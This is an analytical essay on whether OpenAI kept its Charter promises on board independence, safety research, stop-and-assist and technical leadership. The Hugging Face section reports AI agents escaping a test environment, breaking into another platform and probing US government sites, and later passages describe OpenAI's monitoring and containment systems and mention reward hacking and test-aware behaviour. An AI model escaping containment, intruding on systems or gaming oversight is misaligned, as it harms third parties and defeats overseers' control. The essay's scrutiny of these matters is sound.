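Not For Private Gain also questions the independence of the other directors. By its count, six of the ten directors in early September had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Altman has his investments. The chair, Bret Taylor, runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models, and D'Angelo runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major OpenAI customer. Adebayo Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres, and OpenAI sells to Nubank and BNY.

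All six sit on the PBC's nine-member board. If none of them counts as independent, only three directors do, and OpenAI is breaking its promise of an independent majority. If Altman is the only one who doesn't count, the board has eight independent directors. In its tax filing for 2024, OpenAI counted eight of the nonprofit's nine directors as independent, and it has not explained what standard the PBC's board applies now.

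The ties are not equally serious. The New York Stock Exchange, for example, does not consider a director independent if their own company's dealings with the listed company exceed $1 million or 2% of their company's revenue, whichever is greater. BNY would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year with OpenAI to reach that limit, while a young company that builds its product on OpenAI's models could reach it quickly. The advocates' total overstates the board's conflicts by counting Vince and Taylor as equally conflicted, though leaving both out would understate them.

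The overlap matters most when the Foundation and the PBC have different interests. In June 2026 the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI. Not For Private Gain noted that Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to be paying for their part from company funds, and asked whether the Foundation was covering a cost that the PBC should have met. OpenAI has also proposed that AI companies give the US government 5% of their shares. OpenAI's 5% would be worth about $43 billion at the March valuation. It has not said whether it would issue new shares, which would dilute every shareholder, or hand over some of the Foundation's. If it used the Foundation's shares, nine of the eleven directors deciding whether the Foundation should agree would also owe duties to the shareholders who would otherwise share the cost.

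## The promise to do the research that makes AGI safe

Outsiders can't easily tell whether OpenAI's models are safe. This makes conflicts of interest at the company matter more, and it also makes the Charter's next promise hard to check. Under "Long-term safety", OpenAI committed to "doing the research required to make AGI safe" and to getting the rest of the AI community to adopt that research.

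The word "required" makes this a demanding promise. OpenAI committed to doing whatever research safety turns out to need, so hiring researchers and giving them computers would not be enough by itself. If AGI escaped human control, OpenAI could not show that it had kept the promise by pointing to the safety papers it had published.

The promise also limits how fast OpenAI can go, although OpenAI did not spell this out in the Charter. Suppose OpenAI could train an extremely capable model next spring but needed two more years to learn how to control it. If it trained the model in the spring, it would not have done enough research to make the model safe. To keep the promise, it would have to wait or build a weaker model.

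### How anyone could check

OpenAI does not claim to have built AGI yet, so nobody can judge whether its research has made AGI safe. Counting the researchers or computing power devoted to safety measures only effort. A clean safety record with today's models is also weak evidence, because a method that controls them may fail on stronger ones.

A better check is to make the developer argue in advance that its next step is safe, and let others look for flaws in that argument. Aviation and nuclear power companies do this with safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (RL), a form of training by trial and reward. It called full safety cases an "aspirational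 north star". In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI had already supported public standards for when a developer should stop a training run.

Until now OpenAI has mostly relied on its own *Preparedness Framework*, which sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI requires safeguards even during development. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, which management can accept or reject, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions. The thresholds are useful because OpenAI wrote them down before it needed them, but OpenAI runs the tests itself and decides whether its safeguards are good enough.

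### Iterative deployment

In March 2019 OpenAI had about 100 employees, working mainly on capabilities, safety and policy. It defined safety as making sure that AI systems are "aligned with human values", and it worried, among other things, that machines would pursue goals their operators had specified badly. That year it held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse.

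OpenAI later came to rely on iterative deployment, which means releasing systems step by step so that the company and society can learn from their use. *How we think about safety and alignment* explains the change. OpenAI had once expected AGI to arrive suddenly, with a jump from systems that solved toy problems to one that changed the world. In that case, developers could prepare only by treating weak systems with exaggerated caution, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. OpenAI now expected a series of steadily more useful systems, which would let it learn from each release how people misuse a model and where it fails, in time to improve the next one.

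This argument is reasonable, and the release of ChatGPT supports it. Within days, users were getting it to break its rules in ways OpenAI's testers had not fully anticipated. But the strategy works only if each step is small enough for the lessons to carry over. OpenAI warned that findings from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. Learning from users also comes too late if a model does damage before OpenAI releases it.

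Iterative deployment also suits OpenAI's business, since it makes releasing products part of the safety work. But OpenAI wrote that a model's risks might one day outweigh its benefits, in which case it might restrict the model to trusted users, or release tools the AI had developed and keep the AI private.

In the 2026 principles, Altman widened the strategy into "resilience", under which governments, companies and the rest of society prepare for each new level of capability. He added that this was not OpenAI's only safety strategy, and that the company also needed to "continue to do great work on technical alignment". OpenAI could do great work on alignment without solving it. Altman came closer to the Charter when he said he expected periods in which OpenAI would have to work with governments and other developers, and go no further until they had "sufficiently solved" serious alignment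 problems.

### The safety teams

OpenAI's organisational structure is one of the few things outsiders can observe. *OpenAI Report Card* counts four safety teams that the company dissolved in about two years, though OpenAI disputes the last.

| Team | Its job | When it ended | OpenAI's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment, created July 2023 | Controlling AI much smarter than people | May 2024 | It was spreading the work across its research teams |
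| AGI Readiness | Advising on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for AGI | October 2024 | The team's leader, Miles Brundage, was leaving, and its members would join other teams |
| Mission Alignment, created September 2024 | Promoting the mission inside and outside the company | February 2026 | Routine reorganisation |
| Preparedness, created October 2023 | Assessing catastrophic risks | July 2026, according to the Financial Times | It denies disbanding the team |

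The Superalignment team matters most here because its job was to do the research the Charter promised. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led it, and OpenAI gave it four years and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Fortune later reported that the team never received that share. When Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

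Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed the Financial Times' report that OpenAI had split the Preparedness team's work among senior staff in existing teams as part of a streamlining before its stock market listing. OpenAI replied that it had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI that improves itself, all reporting to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The dispute is partly about words, since both accounts have different people in charge of different risks. Constantin objected that no single team now had an overall view of the risks.

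*OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that earlier that month OpenAI had put research and safety under one executive as Jain's predecessor, Johannes Heidecke, left. A good argument for the merger is that the people building a model can ignore a separate safety team or leave it short of computing power, while researchers who work on the model during training can change it. The drawback is that one executive now has to settle conflicts between progress and safety, probably in private. The leader of a separate team can at least object, or resign and say why, as Leike did.

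OpenAI has not published how many people or how much computing power it devotes to safety research, so outsiders cannot tell whether the reorganisations reduced that research or only moved it to other teams.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models, hundreds of its AI agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. California has since sued, and the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

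The incident exposed a gap in iterative deployment, because OpenAI had not released these models. OpenAI was already monitoring its internal coding agents and its frontier training runs, but not every run in which a model could use tools. It could have extended the monitoring and isolated test computers more strictly without a scientific breakthrough. The incident therefore also bears directly on the promise to do safety research, because OpenAI had done enough research to know about these safeguards but had not applied them widely enough.

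### The pauses of 2026

Right after the attack, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. On 7 August it slowed work on Astra, a forthcoming model that was not involved in the attack. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI could not rule out after internal tests that Astra's hacking abilities were "Critical", so it paused activities that did not meet stricter security requirements.

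Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that it had paused RL training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned RL run was still on hold. OpenAI had also built a monitoring system in which detectors continuously inspect a model's internal activity and pass anything worrying to more powerful automated investigators. If staff could not show within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false, they were expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it checked.

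These measures did not prevent another failure, in which a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. It announced the pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites during the summer. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the company would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to need further pauses as AI developed.

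In October OpenAI cut frontier models off from the internet during training, according to Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026). In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI described a central system that can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, and said its strongest models continually test the barriers around its training. OpenAI also requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) that OpenAI now monitors all internal uses that involve tools.

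### Speed or safety

OpenAI's critics say it put speed ahead of this promise. They can point to Leike's resignation, the dissolved teams and OpenAI's removal of the word "safely" from its mission statement. In February 2026 a watchdog claimed that OpenAI had broken California's AI safety law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI rated High for cybersecurity. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied. Above all, OpenAI tested models for dangerous hacking abilities before it had adequate barriers around them, and strengthened the barriers only after the agents had got out.

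In OpenAI's defence, it paused frontier training while its losses were growing and a rival had higher revenue. Yicai's *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (2026), a Chinese business report on the August pause, put OpenAI's second-quarter revenue at $6.7 billion and its operating loss at $12.3 billion, up from $9.3 billion the quarter before. Anthropic's revenue that quarter was more than $11.5 billion, and some of OpenAI's shareholders were disappointed. Anthropic saw no need to pause, arguing that its own safeguards were solid enough, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI said its new security requirements had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

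These costs were real, though they did not affect some of the products most important to OpenAI's revenue. Altman said that OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and that the August pause would affect later ones. Some online commenters quoted by Yicai noted that outsiders have trouble telling a safety pause from a training run that is going badly.

Much of the cost also came from repairing a failure, and paying for repairs does not show that a company took proper care beforehand. The slowdown on Astra is better evidence in OpenAI's favor. It followed a rule OpenAI had written more than a year earlier, and the company acted because it could not rule out the danger, without waiting for Astra to do harm. OpenAI had taken some costly precautions before that, such as spending about six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before releasing it in 2023.

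Based on this record, OpenAI was not keeping the promise in July 2026, even for models well short of AGI. Since August it has come closer to keeping it, making a sacrifice that at least one major rival chose not to make.

### Whether other laboratories adopted OpenAI's work

OpenAI has a good case that it kept its second promise, to drive the adoption of safety research. Its clearest success is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce the kind people prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Paul Christiano, published an early version in 2017, and OpenAI later used the method to build ChatGPT. Anthropic, Google, Meta and most other makers of chatbots have used some form of it.

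Christiano and his colleagues were trying to solve the safety problem of giving a machine a goal that people cannot write down precisely. Companies had another reason to adopt their method, since it makes chatbots more helpful and polite. The method does not guarantee control, because a model can learn to win approval without doing what people want. OpenAI still lists this problem, known as reward hacking, among the risks of its strongest models.

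OpenAI also claims some credit for other companies' safety policies, saying that its Preparedness Framework helped inspire the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed at a summit in Seoul in 2024. That is plausible, but Anthropic had published a similar policy in September 2023, three months before OpenAI's first version. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists conditions for halting development among the features that such policies share.

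Rivals have less reason to copy OpenAI's newer safeguards. A laboratory that adopted its monitoring system might have to use a similar share of its computing power for it, while a competitor that did not could use that power for training. OpenAI shares its understanding of cyber threats with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit. In September 2026 OpenAI also said it would work with other leading laboratories on voluntary safety standards, "with or without government support".

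## The promise to stop competing and assist another project

OpenAI promised in the Charter that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. This is a much bigger commitment than working with rivals on safety standards.

Two laboratories racing each other might both skip precautions, so the promise was meant to let one careful laboratory take its time with its rival's help. OpenAI did not explain what stopping or assisting would involve. It could mean pausing its most advanced training while still selling ChatGPT, or handing over its researchers and computers.

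### The conditions and who judges them

The promise applies only if the other project meets four conditions:

| Condition | What OpenAI would need to know | A reason it could give for saying no |
|---|---|---|
| The project is value-aligned | What its leaders want AGI for, and who controls them | It answers to investors, or to a government OpenAI distrusts |
| The project is safety-conscious | How it tests and contains its models | It has had a serious incident, or has no proven way to control AGI |
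| The project is close to AGI | How good its unreleased models are | Its models still fail at a lot of ordinary work |
| The project is ahead of OpenAI | How the two companies' unreleased models compare | OpenAI has something better in development |

OpenAI judges whether another project meets all four conditions. It said it would work out the specifics in "case-by-case agreements", so the other project would have a say in the terms, but only after OpenAI had decided that it qualified. OpenAI would have to make that decision without some of the most important evidence, because laboratories rarely show unreleased models to their rivals.

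The suggested trigger, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", specifies how close a project must be to building AGI but does not clarify the other conditions. OpenAI did not say whose forecast would count, or whether "success" means building AGI or building it safely. A project with a 60% chance of building AGI in that time, and a 50% chance of making it safe if it does, would meet the trigger under the first meaning but not the second, because its chance of building safe AGI is 30%.

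### A rival at 55% and OpenAI at 60%

If a careful rival had a 55% chance of building AGI within two years and OpenAI had a 60% chance, it would be unclear whether the Charter required OpenAI to stop competing, even if everyone agreed on these figures and on the rival's good intentions.

If a rival project has a better-than-even chance of success but OpenAI is more likely to succeed first, the promise applies on one reading, because the suggested trigger mentions only the rival's chance. On another reading it does not apply, because the promise covers a project that comes close "before we do".

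The gap between the readings is larger than the five points suggest. Let *r* be the rival's chance and *o* be OpenAI's. If the two are independent, and each laboratory is equally likely to finish first when both succeed, the chance that the rival gets there first within two years is

*r*(1 − *o*) + *ro*/2 = *r*(1 − *o*/2).

With *r* = 0.55 and *o* = 0.60, the rival has a 38.5% chance of being first, OpenAI has a 43.5% chance, and there is an 18% chance that neither succeeds in time. If OpenAI had to stop only when a rival was more likely than not to be first, the rival would need about a 71% chance of succeeding in time. The two chances are not independent, since laboratories learn from each other's work, but no degree of dependence would bring this rival's chance of being first above 50%.

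The second reading fits the wording better. It also avoids the absurd result that two laboratories that had made the same promise would each have to stop and help the other. But the first reading fits the purpose better. OpenAI was worried about a race with no time for precautions, and a race is at its worst when the competitors are nearly level. On the second reading, OpenAI could keep racing a close rival for as long as it could claim a narrow lead.

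### Why a laboratory can always decline

A laboratory can honestly conclude that no rival qualifies, because it knows what its own next model can do but has to guess about everyone else's. If a rival releases something better, the laboratory can reasonably expect to catch up in a few months, as leading laboratories often have.

The conditions are also hard to meet together, because a project that takes safety seriously will often move more slowly and fall behind. A project that gets ahead has usually moved fast, which a competitor can cite as evidence that it isn't careful enough.

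People also tend to join or start a lab because they trust it more than the alternatives. OpenAI's founders did not trust Google with AGI, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI after losing confidence in Altman. To name a more responsible rival, the leaders of either company would have to give up the belief that brought them there.

OpenAI could have made the promise harder to evade by naming in advance who would decide whether its conditions had been met. It later agreed to have an independent panel decide whether it had built AGI, when Microsoft had money at stake. It has not announced anything similar for the stop-and-assist clause and does not seem to have published an assessment of any rival against the four conditions.

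### How the promise changed in later statements

OpenAI first restated the promise in March 2019, when it set up the capped-profit company. It said it was willing to merge with a value-aligned organisation, "even if it means reduced or zero payouts to investors", to avoid a race that would make it hard to prioritise safety. This goes beyond the Charter in that a merger is more drastic than assistance, and OpenAI did not repeat the conditions that the other organisation be close to AGI and ahead of OpenAI. But being "willing" to merge is weaker than committing to help.

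By June 2019, OpenAI may have given Microsoft the power to block such a merger. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI #16* quotes an April 2026 *New Yorker* investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. According to the magazine, Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands during the negotiations over Microsoft's 2019 investment. The first was to preserve the clause, which Amodei called "merge and assist". Altman agreed. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger. He later said that "eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed". According to this account, Altman denied that the provision existed until Amodei read it aloud. Altman says he does not remember the exchange.

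Much of the story comes from Amodei, who now runs OpenAI's closest rival. Tech Brew described the same veto but also drew on his notes. If the provision was as he described it, it took away the most complete way of keeping the promise, which was to merge with the other project. OpenAI could still have stopped competing or shared its research without a merger, so Amodei's eighty per cent seems too high. Still, the largest investor would have held a veto over one of the Charter's most demanding commitments, even though investors had just signed agreements accepting that the Charter came before their returns.

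Altman's 2023 essay for OpenAI, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, described the clause as being about "assisting other organizations to advance safety instead of racing with them". The phrase "to advance safety" is new, and it allows a more limited kind of help. A company could send a rival its research on monitoring, for example, and go on building its own models. Altman kept the idea of not racing and expected that AGI developers would need to coordinate to slow down "at critical junctures". He was starting to describe a slowdown by all developers rather than the withdrawal by OpenAI described in the Charter.

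OpenAI came closest to a merger during its board crisis in November 2023. Reuters reported at the time that the directors had approached Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about replacing Altman and combining the two companies, and that he had declined. Ilya Sutskever later confirmed the talks in a deposition for Musk's lawsuit, though he could not remember which side had made contact first. He testified that he had opposed a merger and that the talks ended after Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

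This was probably not an attempt to apply the clause, because OpenAI's models were stronger than Anthropic's at the time and the directors urgently needed a chief executive. But it does show that a board with no financial interest in the company's survival was willing to consider the kind of merger OpenAI had described in 2019.

The 2026 principles contain no promise to stop competing and assist another project. Altman expects only periods of collaboration with "other AGI efforts". Euronews (2026) reported this as the end of OpenAI's promise to step aside. The promise formally survives, because OpenAI still publishes the Charter and the 2025 settlement with the attorneys general required its business to adopt it.

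Altman has a better reason than commercial convenience for dropping the idea. Earlier in April he had written that AGI has a "ring of power" to it that "makes people do crazy things", and that the answer was "for no one to have the ring". Under the stop-and-assist clause, OpenAI would help one project gain that power. Even a careful, well-meaning project would have more power without a strong competitor. The Charter also commits OpenAI to avoid enabling undue concentrations of power, so the two promises could conflict.

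### Anthropic as the obvious candidate

If the clause has ever applied to anyone, it is probably Anthropic. Amodei was at OpenAI when it published the Charter, and he put the clause at the top of his list. *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026), a Reuters report in The Star, suggested that the generative AI boom might have come more slowly without the two companies' rivalry. Murgia's *Can AI’s leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?* (2026) blamed the split between them for a race towards ever more powerful models.

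By September 2026 OpenAI could no longer easily argue that AGI was far away. After the release of GPT-6 Astra, its leaders were openly talking about AGI's arrival, according to *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026). Days later, OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. If OpenAI's leaders thought their own systems were at or near AGI, they should have thought the same of a rival with comparable systems.

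It is harder to say whether Anthropic was ahead. Anthropic was earning more than OpenAI by then, but revenue is a poor measure of progress towards AGI, and only the companies knew what their unreleased models could do.

The evidence about safety was mixed. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic that month, wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon about the danger. He said the company was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

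The Charter's standard is "safety-conscious", which a company whose staff publicly warn about its own risks arguably meets. This is a lower standard than having solved alignment, which, by Pachocki's statement, no company has done. On balance, OpenAI has not clearly broken the promise, because outsiders cannot show that Anthropic was ahead. That also means they could not have shown that OpenAI was obliged to act on it.

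### The testing deal that collapsed

OpenAI could judge a rival's safety much better if it were allowed to test the rival's models. OpenAI and Anthropic tried this in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models and published the results.

OpenAI and Anthropic almost made a more formal arrangement in 2026, The Information reported that September in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. According to a Chinese summary of that report, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, each company would have tested the other's models for vulnerabilities and dangers under a legally binding agreement. Each would have had access only to models already on sale and would have promised not to keep the other's data. The deal reached the contract stage before the companies abandoned it "for unknown reasons", according to coverage quoted in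 Ehsan's *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (2026).

Ehsan, who writes for investors, suggests some reasons for the collapse. A tester learns where a rival's model breaks and could use the model's answers to train a cheaper imitation. These worries alone seem too small to explain the collapse, since any paying customer could already question the same models. Liability may be a better explanation. If a rival warned in writing that a model was dangerous and the company released it anyway, the warning could become evidence in court. Musk, who had proposed something similar, said that "the liability in that case would be enormous". A company could avoid this risk by refusing to be tested, so Ehsan expects such testing to last only if a rule imposes it on everyone.

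OpenAI could not have learned from the deal whether Anthropic was close to AGI, because the deal excluded unreleased models. But it required far less of either company than the Charter requires of OpenAI, and the two companies still could not complete it.

### The call for a slowdown and the antitrust suit

On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. He asked the US government to "mediate or at least enable" cooperation on safety, through a standards body or waivers from antitrust law. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that Altman quickly supported him. Two days after the essay, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or legislation. The next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, disclosed that OpenAI had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for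 several weeks.

Four consumers sued three days later. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes their class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. They allege that the four companies agreed to slow down improvements to competing products, in breach of section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. They want an injunction and triple damages. They rely on executives' public statements, not leaked emails or secret witnesses, and describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They also treat Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk.

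They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake, and they don't need to, because courts generally do not let competitors defend a private agreement to limit output by arguing that less competition is good for the public. Their case is weaker on whether there was an agreement. Executives may call for the same policy without agreeing to do anything, and a company may slow down on its own, as OpenAI had already done in August.

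Others questioned the motives behind the proposal. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, called it "a cartel by another name" that would let the biggest laboratories write the rules for everyone else. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, was "deeply suspicious" of companies that asked for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, because both could protect them from new competitors. The worry is reasonable, since large companies can more easily afford costly safety rules, and a laboratory that is losing ground can gain when everyone slows down.

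Lehane replied that OpenAI did not expect to need a waiver. Airlines already share sensitive safety information, and the Obama administration had confirmed that companies may share information to defend against cyberattacks. Some legal experts think AI safety work could fit under that guidance.

This reply is convincing for sharing information about risks, but much less so for a slowdown. Airlines are allowed to tell each other about a faulty engine part, but not to agree to fly fewer planes. Lehane's examples cover laboratories that only share tests and warnings, but laboratories that agree on how fast to improve their models would be much legally safer with a law or a government order. In July Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff had introduced a bill to exempt some safety cooperation. The administration was not keen on any slowdown, and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, argued that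 "the Chinese won't pause".

The same objection applies more strongly to the Charter, because an agreement by one of the two leading laboratories to stop competing with the other restrains trade more obviously than a shared safety standard does. OpenAI could lawfully stop competing on its own, but the Charter provides for agreements with the other project, and competition authorities would have to approve a merger. This hardly mattered in 2018, when OpenAI was a small nonprofit with no commercial products and so had no customers who would lose a choice. Now that it has a billion users, OpenAI would give up more by keeping its promise and would find it harder to do so legally.

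### Shared limits and standing aside

On 30 November Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, may exceed human abilities. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future, and that every leading laboratory should make the same commitment.

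Shared limits let OpenAI keep its place relative to its rivals, because every laboratory accepts the same restriction and continues to compete. Under the stop-and-assist clause, OpenAI gives up its place, and only the rival it helps has to agree. In 2018 OpenAI promised to accept that disadvantage, whereas *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it wants common rules so that cautious companies are not put at a disadvantage.

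OpenAI's view of competition has also changed. The Charter treated competition late in the development of AGI as a danger. In the November post, Altman and Brockman described commercial competition as a source of progress and choice that also "helps prevent a concentration of power".

They also argued that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it was vastly beyond human understanding. This directly undermines the clause, because if they are right, it isn't enough for the winner of the race to be careful and well-meaning, and helping such a project go faster could be a mistake. But the argument is about superintelligence and the clause is about AGI, so OpenAI could in principle help a rival reach AGI and still insist on limits after that.

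OpenAI could also argue that stopping makes less sense than it did in 2018, when it could imagine a race with one other project that would end if either withdrew. Google, Musk's company and several Chinese laboratories are now in the race too, so Anthropic would still have competitors if OpenAI stopped.

Stopping could still give the leading laboratory more time for safety work. If Anthropic were three months ahead of OpenAI and nine months ahead of everyone else, it could spend three months on extra safety work without losing its lead. If OpenAI stopped competing, Anthropic could spend nine months, or more if OpenAI lent it computers and staff. But if the third laboratory were only four months behind Anthropic, OpenAI's withdrawal would add just one month, and shared limits would be much more useful. The value of the clause depends on how far the third laboratory is behind the second, which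 the Charter does not mention.

One weakness of shared limits is that they need everyone's consent. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories kept to it or what would happen to one that didn't. On the same day, Amodei announced that Anthropic would unilaterally delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment, according to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. OpenAI's pause in September had also been unilateral. OpenAI said the pause had come "at a real competitive cost", though it was responding to a failure of its own containment.

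OpenAI suggested measuring capability with perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests, and it has begun publishing its own scores. Pachocki admits that the scores are hard to compare across laboratories and miss the gains a model makes by reasoning step by step. OpenAI also calculated its scores on private code that outsiders cannot check. If laboratories agreed on a measure and let someone independent verify it, outsiders could also see which of them was ahead. OpenAI would then find it much harder to say that no rival had met the conditions in its Charter.

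## Technical leadership as the reason to build at the frontier

Under "Technical leadership", OpenAI wrote in the Charter that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to deal with AGI's impact on society, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". OpenAI used this argument to justify joining the race to AGI, even though it feared such a race.

A laboratory can be on the cutting edge without being in first place. One that is a few months behind the leader still works with models nearly as strong. OpenAI's sentence therefore requires it to stay near the front, and the case for doing so needs four premises:

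1. Someone will probably build AGI whether or not OpenAI takes part.
2. Whoever builds it will have a large say in how it affects everyone else.
3. People who only study AI or campaign from outside will know too little and have too little influence.
4. OpenAI would use its influence better than whoever would have it otherwise.

OpenAI included only the third premise in the Charter, in one sentence, but the argument fails without the others. If OpenAI would handle AGI no better than Google, for example, the world would gain little from having both at the frontier.

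### Whether AGI would come anyway

In 2023 OpenAI wrote that it did not think it "possible or desirable" for society to stop developing AGI forever. Few people expect a permanent stop, but the decision to build depends more on how soon other companies would have reached AGI without OpenAI. If they would have reached it at about the same time, OpenAI did little harm by joining them. If they would have taken fifteen years longer, OpenAI's decision deprived governments and safety researchers of fifteen years to prepare.

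OpenAI seems to have sped up AI releases. A Reuters investigation, republished by ARY News as *OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), found that in late 2022 Altman ordered staff to fast-track a chatbot after OpenAI heard that Anthropic was working on one. ChatGPT came out two weeks later. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the AI benchmarking company Arena, told Reuters that the two companies were in "all-out war" and that each could now be expected to follow the other's releases quickly.

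The same story also supports OpenAI's argument, since Anthropic already had a chatbot in development. Google also had the money and researchers, and its staff had published the basic design of today's language models in 2017. Without OpenAI, the boom would probably have come later, but perhaps by only a few years.

A simple inequality shows what OpenAI has to believe. Let *q* be the chance that OpenAI builds AGI first. Let *a* be its advantage, meaning how much likelier a good outcome is if OpenAI gets there first than if a rival does. Let *d* be the damage OpenAI does by competing, meaning how much the extra hurry lowers the chance of a good outcome whoever wins. Competing does more good than harm only if

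*q* × *a* > *d*.

If OpenAI has a one-in-three chance of being first and would be 12 percentage points more likely than its rivals to bring about a good outcome, its presence adds four points to the chance of one. If the extra hurry it causes lowers that chance by more than four points, OpenAI should have stayed out. Nobody can measure these quantities, but every new competitor lowers OpenAI's chance of being first (*q*) and probably raises the harm from hurry (*d*), so the argument for building at the frontier was stronger in 2018 than it is now. The inequality leaves out any good a laboratory does without winning, through its research or its example, and much of OpenAI's case rests on that.

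### What only a builder can know or do

OpenAI's best argument for working at the frontier is that some safety research requires capable models. Altman wrote in a 2023 essay that OpenAI's best safety work had come from "working with our most capable models". Some problems, such as a model behaving better when it detects that it is being tested, barely arise in weak systems, so researchers cannot study them properly there.

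Outsiders are also finding it harder to learn about the strongest models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that the average score on an index of how much developers disclose fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 in a year. Stanford's AI Index concluded that "the most capable models are now the least transparent". OpenAI may have good security reasons for secrecy, but because developers chose to disclose less, it can't fairly treat outsiders' ignorance as unavoidable and therefore a reason it must build.

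Outsiders can study a strong model without building one if its developer gives them access. METR, an independent organisation, tests companies' models and investigated OpenAI's Hugging Face incident. Joe Benton, a safety researcher, left Anthropic to join METR in 2026. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) writes that competition pushes every frontier company "to underinvest in safety", because falling behind would harm them too much. If he is right, safety researchers inside a laboratory have better models than outsiders but may lack the time or computing power to use them. OpenAI's Superalignment team had trouble getting computing power, and the problem worsened after the board crisis of November 2023, according to five people familiar with its work who spoke to Fortune (2024).

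METR's position is also weak because it depends on companies for access, though at least some frontier laboratories are willing to grant it.

OpenAI suggested a test of its own in 2023, when Altman wrote that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress needed to increase. If it did, OpenAI could show that its work at the frontier was making AI safer on balance. OpenAI has not published a measure of this ratio, and one would be hard to construct.

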